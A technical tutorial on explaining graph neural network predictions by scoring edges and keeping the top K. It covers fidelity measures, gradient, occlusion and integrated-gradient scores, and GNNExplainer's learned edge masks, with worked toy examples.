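# Explaining graph neural network predictions by scoring edges and keeping the top K

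## What it means to explain a prediction with a few edges

A graph neural network (GNN) makes predictions from a graph, which is a set of nodes and the edges that join them. In a molecule, the nodes are atoms and the edges are chemical bonds; in a social network, the nodes are people and the edges are friendships. People use GNNs to discover drugs, recommend products and monitor financial transactions. A GNN outputs a class or a probability, but this output doesn't show which parts of the graph were responsible for it. A common way to explain the prediction is to score every edge by how much it contributed and keep the K edges with the highest scores. These edges form an explanatory subgraph that is small enough for a chemist or an analyst to inspect.

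Much of the research follows a formulation in *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019). The paper's opening example is a GNN that uses a network of friendships to predict which sport a person will take up. If it predicts basketball, the explanation consists of a few friendships in one part of the person's circle, where people enjoy ball games, and a few of those people's recorded traits. Much of the later work sets aside the traits and focuses on the edges.

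### From messages to a prediction

Take one person v in that network, and v's friends. Everyone starts with a list of numbers, the node's representation h, which encodes what the data record about that person. One layer of the GNN then updates v in three steps:

- m(u→v) = MSG(h(u), h(v)) computes a message from each friend u;
- a(v) = AGG{m(u→v)} combines the messages from all of v's friends;
- h′(v) = UPDATE(h(v), a(v)) turns the combined message and v's old representation into a new one.

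All nodes go through these steps at the same time, using the same learned functions. The next layer repeats the steps on the new representations. Architectures differ in how they combine the messages. The graph isomorphism network (GIN) adds them up unchanged. The graph convolutional network (GCN) scales the messages down before adding them, by an amount that depends on how many neighbours the two nodes on the edge have. The graph attention network (GAT) multiplies each message by a weight computed from the representations.

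One layer of a graph neural network passes information to node v from its neighbors, and a second adds information from their neighbors. After L layers, v's representation depends on nodes up to L steps away. These nodes and the edges that carry their messages to v form v's computation graph. No message from outside it can affect the prediction, so an explainer only needs to consider the edges inside it. In *Measuring What Matters*, for example, Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026) discard all other edges before sorting by score.

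In node classification, the GNN turns v's final representation into one raw score per class, called a logit, and then turns the logits into probabilities. In graph classification, it first pools the final representations of all nodes into a single vector, for instance by adding them, and then scores the whole graph, for example to classify a molecule as toxic or harmless. The computation graph is then the entire input. Ying and colleagues point out that the edges selected to explain a node's prediction tend to be connected, since an edge cut off from v cannot pass information to it, whereas those selected for a whole graph may form separate pieces, such as two chemical groups at opposite ends of a molecule.

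### Explaining a network after training

GNNExplainer is a post-hoc explainer, which means it explains a prediction of a trained GNN without changing the network. Some other networks produce an explanation as part of predicting. *Graph Learning* (2025), a survey, describes these as working in two stages. One module extracts a key subgraph, and a predictor then computes the answer from it, so the explanation is by construction what the predictor received. A post-hoc subgraph is a hypothesis about a network that received the whole graph, and it can be wrong. However, post-hoc explanation works on a GNN that is already trained and in use.

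Ying and colleagues object to explaining predictions with the edge weights that attention networks already compute. They argue that an edge's weight is the same whichever node's prediction one wants to explain, although the edge can be essential for one node and irrelevant to another.

### Choosing K edges out of M

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforced Causal Explainer for Graph Neural Networks*, state the task formally. Given a graph whose edge set E has M members, a trained GNN, the class c that it predicted and a number K, find

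the set S ⊆ E with |S| = K that maximises A(S),

where A(S) measures how much the edges in S contribute to the output for class c. Explainers differ in what they put in the place of A. One simple choice is the probability that the GNN gives to c when S is all that remains of the graph's edges.

The class c is the one the GNN predicted, whether or not it is correct. If a GNN classifies a harmless molecule as toxic, the explanation should consist of the bonds that caused the error, since someone debugging the model needs to find those. One can also replace c with the true class, but Ying and colleagues note that this answers the different question of how to make the model predict a desired class.

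Trying every candidate subgraph is feasible only on tiny graphs. Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020) note in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* that a graph with M edges has 2^M candidates, because each edge is either in or out. For 30 edges, that is more than a billion. Fixing K reduces the number, but often not enough. There are 142,506 ways to choose 5 edges out of 30, and about 30 million ways to choose 10, the number that both Ying and colleagues and Luo and colleagues use for molecules. If the GNN needs a thousandth of a second per candidate, explaining a single prediction takes under three minutes for 5 edges and more than eight hours for 10. Choosing 10 edges out of 100 would take about 550 years. Wang and colleagues describe the problem as NP-hard in general, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently.

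Scoring the edges replaces this search with a sort. The explainer computes one number per edge and keeps the K edges with the highest numbers. The experimental survey *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2022) reports that most GNN explainers work this way, though some use a score threshold instead of a fixed K. If A(S) is the sum of the scores in S, the sort finds the best set of K edges, because swapping a selected edge for an unselected one can never raise the total. If edges matter only in combination, the sort may miss the best set.

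The way software stores edges and breaks ties affects the ranking. Software usually stores an undirected edge as two directed arcs, one each way, and an explainer may score them separately. Xu, Tao and Tan (2026), in *Automorphism-Induced Non-Canonicity in Top-k Explanations of Graph Neural Networks*, add the two scores together before selecting edges. They also examined ties in 25 molecules, each with two interchangeable nitro groups (a nitrogen atom bound to two oxygen atoms, written NO2). A gradient-based explainer gave the two groups exactly equal scores, but with K = 10, the selection contained only one of the groups in 6 of the 25 molecules. Which one it was depended on the order in which the software had stored the edges. The sample is small, but the mechanism is not in doubt, since a sort has to put equal scores in some order.

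### Size, sufficiency and necessity

The size of an explanation is easy to measure. Sparsity is the share of edges left out:

Sparsity = 1 − K/M.

Keeping 5 of 30 edges gives a sparsity of 0.83. But papers do not all count the same things. *View-based Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (2024) counts both nodes and edges, so a sparsity of 0.8 in one paper may not match 0.8 in another.

To measure whether the selected edges are the ones the GNN relied on, researchers change the graph and run the GNN again. Write p(X) for the probability of class c when the GNN receives only the edges in X. The two standard measures are

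Fid- = p(E) − p(S),

Fid+ = p(E) − p(E \ S),

where E \ S stands for all the edges outside the explanation. Fid- is the fall in probability when only the explanation is kept, so a value near zero means that the explanation is sufficient for the prediction. Fid+ is the fall when the explanation is taken away, and a large value means that it is necessary. The plus and minus signs in the names are labels and have nothing to do with the sign of the result. Li and colleagues call the second quantity simply "fidelity".

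A set of edges can be sufficient for a prediction without being necessary, and vice versa. Suppose a GNN predicts that a molecule is mutagenic (liable to cause genetic mutations) whenever it contains at least one nitro group, and a molecule contains two. Either group alone is sufficient, so its Fid- is about zero. Its Fid+ is also about zero, because the prediction stays the same when only one group is removed. Now suppose a GNN's prediction depends on a complete ring, and the molecule has only one. Removing any edge of the ring changes the prediction, so each edge is necessary, but no single edge is sufficient. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) requires a good explanation to be both sufficient and necessary. In the molecule with two nitro groups, such an explanation would have to include both groups, making it twice as large as one that is only sufficient.

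A GNN small enough to work out by hand makes the arithmetic concrete. It has one layer and adds up the messages that arrive at a node v. Node v has four neighbours, each message is a single number, and the sum of the four is the logit z for the class in question, with no constant term and no contribution from v itself. The probability is 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The four edges contribute +3, +1, −1 and −2, so the logit is 1 and the probability is 0.731. Taking each edge in turn as the whole explanation (K = 1, sparsity 0.75) gives:

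| Edge | Probability if kept alone | Fid- | Probability if removed | Fid+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | 0.953 | −0.222 | 0.119 | 0.612 |
| +1 | 0.731 | 0.000 | 0.500 | 0.231 |
| −1 | 0.269 | 0.462 | 0.881 | −0.150 |
| −2 | 0.119 | 0.612 | 0.953 | −0.222 |

As expected, the +3 edge has by far the highest Fid+. Its Fid- is negative because the GNN gives the class a higher probability with that edge alone (0.953) than with the whole graph (0.731). *View-based Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* treats a value at or below zero as desirable, so the +3 edge also does best by that standard. However, the output to be explained was 0.731, and the probability rose above it only because the explanation leaves out the −1 and −2 edges, which lowered it. Choosing the edge with Fid- closest to zero does not help either, because that selects the +1 edge, which reproduces 0.731 exactly only because its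 contribution happens to equal the total. Fid+ is needed to show that the +1 edge is the weaker choice.

Negative values also occur outside toy examples. The survey *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020) compared explainers on six datasets at a sparsity of 0.7. SubgraphX, which searches for connected subgraphs, had a negative average Fid- on five of them. The same comparison shows why neither measure means much without a baseline. On one synthetic dataset, removing randomly chosen edges lowered the probability by 0.490, and removing the edges GNNExplainer chose lowered it by 0.497.

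These formulas can also use logits instead of probabilities, which gives the +3 edge a Fid- of −2 and a Fid+ of exactly 3, its own contribution. A coarser version records only whether the predicted class changes, so the edge has a Fid- of 0 and a Fid+ of 1. "Removing" an edge can mean deleting it or silencing its message. Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026) prove in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* that the two have the same effect for a plain sum, as in the toy network. In a GCN or a GAT, the results can differ.

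### Planted motifs and the usual test data

Real graphs rarely come with a known correct explanation, so researchers build graphs that have one. They attach a small pattern, called the planted motif, to a larger random graph and use the motif to determine the label. Ying and colleagues treat the explanation as a classification of edges, in which edges inside the motif are the positives and the explainer's scores are the predictions. Luo and colleagues measure the result by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen motif edge scores higher than a randomly chosen edge outside the motif. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

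The AUC is computed from the whole ranking, so it does not depend on K. A graph with 6 motif edges and 24 others has 144 pairs of one motif edge and one other edge. If five motif edges lead the ranking and the sixth comes after 12 of the other edges, the explainer orders 132 pairs correctly and its AUC is 0.917, but the top six edges include only five of the motif's. Both figures measure agreement with the rule that generated the labels, which the trained GNN may not have learned in that form.

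BA-Shapes is the standard synthetic dataset for node classification. Ying and colleagues started with a 300-node Barabási–Albert graph, a random graph in which a few nodes have very many connections. They attached 80 five-node "houses" (a square with a triangular roof) and added some random edges across the whole graph. The GNN classifies each node as the top, middle or bottom of a house, or as outside the houses. Tree-Cycles and Tree-Grid are built the same way, but the base is a binary tree and the attached motifs are six-node rings and three-by-three grids, respectively.

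For graph classification, Luo and colleagues created BA-2Motifs, in which half the graphs contain a house motif and the other half contain a five-node ring. They report 800 graphs in the text but 1,000 in the table of statistics. A house is a five-node ring with one extra edge across it, so a GNN could in principle separate the two classes without using the whole motif.

The most common real data are molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations in bacteria. Ying and colleagues and Luo and colleagues both call their set of 4,337 molecules "MUTAG", but its proper name is Mutagenicity. *MBExplainer* (2024) describes the original MUTAG as a much smaller collection of 188 nitroaromatic compounds. Xu and colleagues say that the early papers used the larger set and that people often confuse the two. The totals that Luo and colleagues print for "MUTAG" support this, since they average 30.32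 nodes and 61.54 edges per molecule. *NICE* (2026) gives Mutagenicity an average of 30.32 atoms and 30.77 bonds, which is 61.54 edges when each bond is counted in both directions.

The expected explanation for these molecules has also changed. Ying and colleagues considered their method successful when it highlighted carbon rings along with the nitro and amino groups (NO2 and NH2). Luo and colleagues observed that carbon rings occur in both mutagenic and harmless molecules, and accepted only the two chemical groups as motifs. Since harmless molecules have no such motif, they computed the AUC only on the mutagenic ones.

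## Scoring edges by gradients and by deletion

The simplest edge importance scores need only the trained GNN. Give every edge e a weight w(e) that multiplies the messages it carries. At a weight of 1 the edge works as usual, and at 0 it carries nothing. The logit z for class c is then a function of M weights, and the score of an edge describes how z responds when its weight changes. There are three common ways to measure this:

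- gradient: G(e) = ∂z/∂w(e), with all weights at 1;
- occlusion: O(e) = z(all weights at 1) − z(w(e) at 0, the others at 1);
- integrated gradients: IG(e) = ∫₀¹ ∂z/∂w(e) dα, with all weights at α.

*Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (He, Mishne and colleagues, 2025) analyses the gradient and occlusion formulas. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients for inputs such as pixels and words. Di Mauro and colleagues apply the method to edge weights.

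All three scores are based on gradients. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, point out that occlusion, like integrated gradients, is an average gradient, taken while one input moves from zero to its actual value and the others stay fixed. So the plain gradient is taken at the intact graph, occlusion averages the gradient over graphs in which only edge e's weight is reduced, and integrated gradients average it over graphs in which all edge weights are reduced together.

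### What the scores cost

A forward pass runs the GNN once. A backward pass works back from the output and computes the derivatives for all edges at once, so the gradient takes very little compute. Occlusion needs a separate forward pass for every edge. Integrated gradients approximates the integral with an average over m evenly spaced values of α. The table assumes m = 50.

| Score | Passes in general | Molecule with 31 bonds | Computation graph with 5,000 edges |
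|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 forward, 1 backward | 1 forward, 1 backward | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Occlusion | M + 1 forward | 32 forward | 5,001 forward |
| Integrated gradients | m forward, m backward | 50 forward, 50 backward | 50 forward, 50 backward |

Occlusion takes less compute than integrated gradients on a molecule but far more on a large social network. *EiG-Search* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) scores edges by deletion and then searches for the best explanation size. Both steps together took 0.14 seconds per molecule on Mutagenicity, compared with 1.44 seconds for GNNExplainer. Lu, Liu and colleagues call their score a "linear gradient", but He and Mishne show that for a single edge it is the same as occlusion.

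For the gradient and integrated gradients, the scores of an undirected edge's two arcs sum to the score of a single weight shared by both arcs. Occlusion scores do not add up this way, so one has to delete both arcs at once, as Lu and colleagues do.

### Scores that add up

Integrated gradients have a property called completeness:

Σ IG(e) = z(all weights at 1) − z(all weights at 0).

The scores of all edges add up to the difference between the output for the whole graph and the output when no messages flow. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, adding up the slopes along a path gives the total change. Comparing the sum of the scores with the true difference therefore checks the approximation. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the difference, and they advise using more steps if the two don't match. For a highly nonlinear translation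 network, they used 100 to 1,000.

A GNN's output is often not zero without any messages, because the GNN can learn a lot from a node's own features. If the logit is 5.0 with all edges and 4.5 with none, the edge scores add up to only 0.5. An explainer will still return a top K, but it is more important to know that the edges made little difference overall.

Sundararajan and colleagues also prove that, among methods that add up gradients along a single path from baseline to input, only the straight path always gives equal scores to interchangeable inputs. This is a good argument for integrated gradients but not a decisive one, because such results fix the class of methods and the path in advance, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes.

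### The four-edge example again

In the toy network from the previous section, the logit is

z = 3w₁ + w₂ − w₃ − 2w₄.

The derivative of z with respect to w₁ is 3 whatever the weights are, so averaging it along a path changes nothing, and deleting the edge lowers z by exactly 3. The same holds for the other edges, so all three methods return +3, +1, −1 and −2. These scores add up to 1, which is the difference between the logit of the whole graph (1) and the logit without any messages (0). Ancona and colleagues prove more generally that such scores correctly predict the effect of removing any set of inputs only if the model behaves linearly, and that the methods all agree in that case.

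Explaining the probability instead of the logit is enough to separate them:

| Edge | Gradient | Occlusion | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | 0.590 | 0.612 | 0.693 |
| +1 | 0.197 | 0.231 | 0.231 |
| −1 | −0.197 | −0.150 | −0.231 |
| −2 | −0.393 | −0.222 | −0.462 |

The integrated gradients add up to 0.231, the difference between the probability for the whole graph (0.731) and the probability without messages (0.5). The occlusion scores add up to 0.47, which has no particular meaning. These scores match the Fid+ column of the earlier table because Fid+ for a one-edge explanation is the occlusion score on the probability. Occlusion therefore has a built-in advantage in any test that uses Fid+ with a small K.

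### Saturated and inactive units

Most GNNs contain rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Sundararajan and colleagues use the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) to show how ReLUs can make a gradient misleading. The function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, or saturates. At x = 2, the gradient is 0, even though the output is 1 only because of x. On a graph, x could be the sum of the messages arriving at a node. The table gives this case and two variations on it.

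| Output | Edge | Gradient | Occlusion | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − ReLU(1 − 2w₁) | w₁ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 − ReLU(1 − w₁ − w₂) | w₁ or w₂ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| ReLU(w₁ − 2w₂) | w₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ReLU(w₁ − 2w₂) | w₂ | 0 | −1 | 0 |

With a single strong edge, only the gradient fails. Lu and colleagues prefer deletion to gradients for this reason, and they write that their score does not saturate. That is too strong. When two edges are each sufficient to reach the flat part, as with the two nitro groups in the earlier molecule, deleting either one changes nothing and both get an occlusion score of 0. Integrated gradients split the credit between them, because the path passes through graphs in which both edges are weak. (Edges that matter only in combination cause the opposite problem, since occlusion gives each of them full credit.)

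In the last example, the second edge keeps the unit inactive, so deleting that edge would switch the unit on and raise the output from 0 to 1. Occlusion measures this change, but both gradient methods return 0 because the unit is inactive all along the path. Integrated gradients satisfy completeness here, since the output is 0 at both ends, but they still miss the suppression. He and Mishne describe inactive units as a general obstacle to analysing nonlinear GNNs, because one can't tell from a zero gradient what an edge would do if the unit were active.

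Which failure matters more may depend on K. Ancona and colleagues removed pixels from an image of a handwritten digit in the order each method ranked them. Occlusion's ranking changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels the ranking by integrated gradients had the larger effect. They conclude that occlusion is better at capturing the effects of individual inputs, and integrated gradients at capturing the combined effect of several. This would favour occlusion for a five-edge explanation, although results from a digit image may not carry over to molecules.

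### A separate score for each layer

Depth can also make gradient and occlusion scores differ, even without ReLUs. The same edge weight scales messages in every layer, so a GNN that is linear in the node features can be nonlinear in the edge weights. For example, a two-layer linear GNN might sum neighbours' messages on a graph where node v starts with the value 1 and its only neighbour, u, starts with 0. The 1 travels to u in the first layer and back to v in the second, and is multiplied by the edge weight w each time, so the output at v is z = w². At w = 1, the edge's gradient is 2, but its occlusion score and integrated gradient are both 1.

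He and Mishne give each edge a separate weight in each layer. In the example, z becomes the product of two different weights, and in both layers the edge has a gradient of 1 and an occlusion score of 1. They prove that this works for any GNN that adds up messages and has no nonlinear functions or constant terms. The contribution of the edge from i to j in layer ℓ is

C(i→j, ℓ) = ∂z/∂h_j(ℓ) · ∂h_j(ℓ)/∂h_i(ℓ−1) · h_i(ℓ−1).

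From right to left, the three factors are the representation that i sends, the effect of that representation on j, and the effect of j on the output. The proof splits the output into contributions from paths that run from the input features to the final layer. Every path crosses exactly one edge in layer ℓ, so the paths can be grouped by that edge, and the contributions of the layer's edges add up to z. Deleting an edge removes exactly the paths that cross it. Layerwise gradients and layerwise occlusion are therefore equal, and deleting several edges from the same layer lowers z by the sum of their scores. In this setting, top-K selection within a layer finds exactly the K edges that give the highest logit when they are the only ones left in that layer.

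Real GNNs are not linear. He and Mishne extend the result to ReLU networks by assuming that every unit is active independently and with the same probability, which makes the network linear on average. This assumption is unrealistic, since whether a unit is active depends on the messages it receives. Their experiments are more persuasive. In a four-layer ReLU network, layerwise gradients and layerwise occlusion produced very similar scores in every layer. They also report support for the equivalence on eight real datasets with GCNs, GATs and GINs of up to five layers. However, they measured similarity by the cosine between the two lists of scores, and two lists with a high cosine can still have different top K edges.

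Scoring an edge separately at each layer can reveal information that a single score hides. By the chain rule, an edge's ordinary gradient is the sum of its layerwise gradients. An edge that contributes +2 in the first layer and −2 in the second therefore gets a total of 0 and drops out of the ranking, even though the GNN used it in both layers. A single score also loses the order in which edges carry information. If information from a distant node reaches v through three edges in turn, the layerwise scores show which edge carried it at each step, while a list of the three edges could equally describe three independent influences.

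He and Mishne tested this on random graphs of 1,000 nodes, 50 of them "infected". The four-layer GNN predicted how many steps each node was from the nearest infected node, so the correct explanation was a path. A search through the computation graph using layerwise derivatives returned the true path for 99.07% of the nodes tested. AMP-ave, an earlier method that averages over the numbers in each node's representation, returned it for 91.12% in about the same time. The test was favourable because the GNN made no errors and they included only nodes with a single shortest path.

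The disadvantage is that each edge now has L scores, and choosing K edges of the original graph requires combining them. Adding them up gives the ordinary gradient again, with its cancellations. Selecting the highest-scoring pairs of edge and layer avoids this, but the result is harder to draw and read.

### Signed and absolute rankings

A positive score means that the edge raises the output for class c, and a negative score means that the edge lowers it. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) observes that completeness gives the sign and size of a score their meaning, since each score is then a share of a known total. The sign of a plain gradient is less informative because it describes only the effect of a small change in the edge's weight. He and Mishne lowered the weight of each edge from 1 to 0 in steps of 0.05 and recorded whether its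 gradient changed sign. Only a small percentage of the gradients did in node classification, but almost all did in graph classification, so a positive gradient there doesn't guarantee that deleting the edge would lower the output.

The top K edges depend on whether edges are ranked by signed score or by absolute value. With K = 2, the signed ranking of the toy network selects the +3 and +1 edges, and the absolute ranking selects +3 and −2. Keeping only the signed pair gives a logit of 4 and a probability of 0.982. Keeping only the absolute pair gives a logit of 1 and a probability of 0.731, the same as for the whole graph, because the two omitted edges happen to cancel.

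The signed ranking is the right one for an explanatory subgraph that is meant to show the evidence for a class. However, if K is larger than the number of positive edges, the subgraph will also include evidence against the class, as happens in the toy network at K = 3. The absolute ranking suits a different purpose, such as finding out why the GNN was less confident than expected, but the drawing should then mark which edges are negative. The absolute ranking is also more sensitive to the choice of output. On the logit, the −2 edge ranks second by absolute value under every method, but occlusion on the probability ranks the +1 edge slightly ahead of it (0.231 against 0.222).

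The difference between keeping the gradient's sign and dropping it probably shows up in published comparisons. Saliency takes the absolute value of the gradient, which hides negative evidence, as Ancona and colleagues point out. Input×Gradient multiplies the signed gradient by the input. Since an edge's weight is 1, the multiplication changes nothing, and on edges the two methods should differ only in the absolute value. In the node classification tests of Nerini and colleagues, edge rankings from Input×Gradient scored 0.86 and those from Saliency 0.68, where a random order would score about 0.5. However, the measure gives higher scores when the output falls quickly, which favors a signed ranking.

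With more than two classes, negative scores can disappear for reasons unrelated to the graph. He and Mishne trained a one-layer GNN to predict whether a node has more red or more blue neighbours. For a "red" prediction, the gradient was positive for edges to red neighbours and negative for edges to blue ones. When they added green as a third class, edges to the other colours no longer received negative scores, because the GNN could collect the evidence for each class separately. An edge can then raise the red logit but raise the blue logit even more. Scoring edges on a margin, the logit of class c minus a combination of the other logits, can detect this. Di Mauro and colleagues examine such a margin as one of several outputs.

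### When to start with these scores

The evidence on how well these methods rank edges is mixed. Lu and colleagues found that integrated gradients did slightly worse than simpler gradient methods on three graph classification datasets, but they scored the methods by Fid+ minus Fid-, and the simpler methods selected nodes rather than edges. *GInX-Eval* (Amara, El-Assady and Ying, 2023) removed the top-ranked edges, fine-tuned the GNN on the reduced graphs and measured the drop in accuracy. By that test, gradient methods and occlusion were often no better than a random ranking. However, a fine-tuned GNN can learn to use other edges, so the test shows whether the removed edges held information that the remaining edges lacked, not necessarily whether the original GNN relied on them.

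The signed gradient is a sensible place to start when there are many predictions to explain or the graphs are large. It takes one forward and one backward pass, has no settings to tune and gives the same answer every time. It is also a useful baseline for more elaborate methods, since learned masks often follow the signs of the gradients. For molecules and other small graphs, occlusion takes little more compute and measures the effect of actually deleting an edge. Integrated gradients are worth the extra passes when many gradients are close to zero although the GNN is confident, or when the user needs scores that add up to a known total.

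On a small graph, it makes sense to compute both gradient and occlusion scores. If they select the same K edges, the selection at least doesn't depend on which score is used. If they disagree, the output is not linear in the edge weights, so single-edge scores may be a poor guide to the selected edges' combined effect.

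## Learning an edge mask for a single prediction

Gradients and deletion score each edge separately, whereas GNNExplainer adjusts the weights of all edges together to preserve the GNN's prediction while keeping their sum as small as possible. These weights form a mask, which is soft if they lie between 0 and 1 and hard if each is exactly 0 or 1. GNNExplainer learns a new soft mask for every prediction and uses its weights as edge importance scores. Ying and colleagues published the method in 2019, and it is still a standard baseline, for example in the 2026 benchmark by Nerini and colleagues.

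### From mutual information to a loss

The method starts from mutual information, which measures how much one thing reduces the uncertainty about another. For the GNN's output Y and a subgraph S, it is

MI(Y, S) = H(Y) − H(Y | S),

where H stands for entropy. Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. The trained GNN does not change, so H(Y) is a constant, and maximising the mutual information means minimising

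H(Y | S) = −Σₖ pₖ(S) log pₖ(S),

where pₖ(S) is the probability of class k when the GNN receives only S.

This entropy is low whenever the GNN is confident, even about a different class. In the four-edge toy network, the entropy is 0.58 for the whole graph (with natural logarithms). If only the −1 and −2 edges remain, it falls to 0.19, although the original class then has a probability of 0.047. In practice, Ying and colleagues minimise the cross-entropy to the predicted class, −log p(S), where p is the probability of that class. This loss is low only when the GNN is confident about that class.

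To avoid searching all 2^M subgraphs, Ying and colleagues treat S as a random graph in which each edge e is present with probability w(e), independently of the others (a mean-field approximation). They want to minimise the average loss over these random graphs. They approximate this average with a single run on the average graph, in which w(e) multiplies the messages that edge e carries. The loss is now a function of M numbers, and gradient descent can lower it.

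Both approximations have drawbacks. Treating edges as independent rules out expressing a choice such as "one nitro group or the other, but not both". Moving the average inside the GNN relies on Jensen's inequality, which requires the loss to be convex (bowl-shaped) in the edge weights. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that this does not hold for neural networks, but they defend the step with experiments. They report that after they added penalties to the loss, the search often ended in a local minimum that gave a good explanation.

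Even if the loss were convex, the new objective would be a lower bound on the old one, not an upper bound as the paper claims, because Jensen's inequality makes the loss on the average graph less than or equal to the average loss. A low loss for the soft mask therefore does not guarantee a low loss for the subgraphs that the mask represents.

Without convexity, gradient descent can also miss a good mask. The unit ReLU(w₁ − 2w₂) from the previous section has its highest output when the first edge has weight 1 and the second has weight 0. If both weights start near 0.5, the unit is inactive and both gradients are 0, so the prediction can't guide gradient descent toward those weights.

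### The algorithm and its settings

Gradient descent works best with parameters that can take any value. Each edge therefore has a parameter θ(e), which the sigmoid function σ turns into a weight between 0 and 1. The loss for the edge mask is

L = −log p(w) + a Σ w(e) + (b/M) Σ H(w(e)),

with H(w) = −w log w − (1 − w) log(1 − w).

The first term is low when the masked graph still leads to the predicted class. The size penalty a raises the loss with every unit of weight. The entropy penalty b is largest at a weight of 0.5 and zero at 0 and 1, so it favours weights close to 0 or 1. The pseudocode below follows the implementation in DGL (Deep Graph Library) but omits the handling of node features.

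```
input: trained GNN, graph with M edges, number of steps T, penalties a and b, size K
c ← class that the GNN predicts for the whole graph
for every edge e:  θ(e) ← random number near 0
repeat T times:
    for every edge e:  w(e) ← σ(θ(e))
    p ← probability of c when w(e) multiplies the messages on each edge e
    L ← −log p + a · Σ w(e) + (b/M) · Σ H(w(e))
    change every θ(e) by one gradient step that lowers L
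for every edge e:  w(e) ← σ(θ(e))
return the K edges with the largest w(e)
```

The GNN's parameters stay fixed while the mask is learned. Each step takes one forward and one backward pass, so 100 steps take about twice as much compute as integrated gradients with 50 steps. Each prediction needs a new mask learned from scratch, which Luo and colleagues consider impractical when there are many nodes to explain.

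Users have to choose the penalties and the number of steps, and the usual values differ. Ying and colleagues used a size penalty of 0.005 and took 100 to 300 steps at a learning rate of 0.001. By default, DGL and PyG (PyTorch Geometric), another library for GNNs, use the same size penalty, an entropy penalty of 1, and 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.01. DIG, a third library, sets both edge penalties to 0.001. Two papers that report results for "GNNExplainer with default settings" may therefore have minimised different losses.

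Users must also choose which class to explain. PyG's user guide, *Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, distinguishes explaining the "model" from explaining the "phenomenon" behind the data. For a post-hoc explanation of a prediction, the right setting is "model", with the predicted class as the target. The original method also learns a mask over node features alongside the edge mask. PyG lets users turn off the feature mask, which makes sense if they only want to rank edges, because it would otherwise also weaken the messages while the edge mask is being learned.

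Finally, users have to turn the soft mask into a subgraph. PyG can keep either the top K edges or all edges above a fixed threshold. Ying and colleagues instead used the highest threshold that left a connected piece of at least the desired size, and kept all tied edges. For node classification, this piece had to contain the explained node. Keeping the top K edges doesn't require the subgraph to be connected or to contain that node. *Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference Selection* (2026) notes that the top edges of a mask may be disconnected, which lowers the scores of mask-based methods compared with methods that search only for connected subgraphs.

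### How the size penalty sets the weights

The toy network shows how strongly the weights depend on the size penalty. Suppose each weight can take any value from 0 to 1, and leave out the entropy penalty. The logit is again

z = 3w₁ + w₂ − w₃ − 2w₄,

and for an edge that contributes c to it, the slope of the loss is

∂L/∂w = a − (1 − p)c.

This slope is always positive for the −1 and −2 edges, so lowering their weights reduces the loss, and the weights go to 0. A positive edge gains weight only while (1 − p)c exceeds a. Adding a positive edge makes the prediction more confident, which shrinks 1 − p and reduces the benefit of adding the others.

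With only the +3 edge left, p is 0.953 and 1 − p is 0.047. For the +3 edge, (1 − p)c is 0.142, well above a penalty of a = 0.05, so its weight stays at 1. For the +1 edge, (1 − p)c is 0.047, just below the penalty, so its weight falls to 0. With a = 0.02, the +1 edge gains weight until 1 − p falls to 0.02, at a logit of 3.89 and an edge weight of 0.89. The table includes two other penalties.

| Size penalty a | +3 edge | +1 edge | −1 edge | −2 edge | Probability with the mask |
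|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.982 |
| 0.02 | 1 | 0.89 | 0 | 0 | 0.980 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.953 |
| 0.3 | 0.73 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.900 |

The loss in this example is convex, so these masks are the best possible and do not depend on where the search starts. The +1 edge contributes 1 to the logit in every row, but its weight ranges from 0 to 1. At the usual penalty of 0.005, the +3 and +1 edges get the same weight, so their weights don't show which matters more.

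The weights also depend on the rest of the input. Suppose node v's own features added 7 to the logit. Even without any messages, 1 − p would then be 0.0009, and (1 − p)c would be 0.0027 for the +3 edge. At a = 0.005, every weight would go to 0, although each edge would contribute as much to the logit as before.

The effect of the size penalty also depends on the number of edges. If five edges contribute 1 each to a logit of 5, a penalty of 0.005 leaves all their weights at 1. If 100 edges contribute 0.05 each to the same logit, the weights stop growing when p reaches 0.9, and they average only 0.44. This is a good reason to follow PyG's advice and adjust the penalty to the average number of neighbours per node.

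Luo and colleagues compare the masked output with the GNN's full original distribution over the classes instead of only its predicted class, which changes the mask again. In the toy network, the aim is then to reproduce the original probability of 0.731 rather than get as close to 1 as possible. With a = 0.02, the best mask gives the +3 edge a weight of 0.32 and every other edge 0.

A mask weight therefore reflects whether, given the other weights, the edge improved the prediction enough to justify its penalty, and isn't a direct measure of importance. A weight of 0.89 doesn't mean that an edge is 89% as important as an edge with a weight of 1, and a weight of 0 doesn't mean that the GNN ignored the edge. Anyone who uses GNNExplainer should at least try several size penalties and check whether the top K edges stay the same.

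### What the entropy penalty adds

He, Mishne and colleagues work out the slope of the entropy term for a single edge. Including the factor b, it is

−(b/M) log(w/(1 − w)) = −bθ/M.

The slope of the entropy term is 0 at a weight of 0.5, and on either side it pushes the weight toward the nearer end of the range. Since the weights start at 0.5 on average, He and colleagues conclude that the term has no effect at first. It then speeds up whatever movement the rest of the loss has started, as long as the rest keeps pushing in the same direction.

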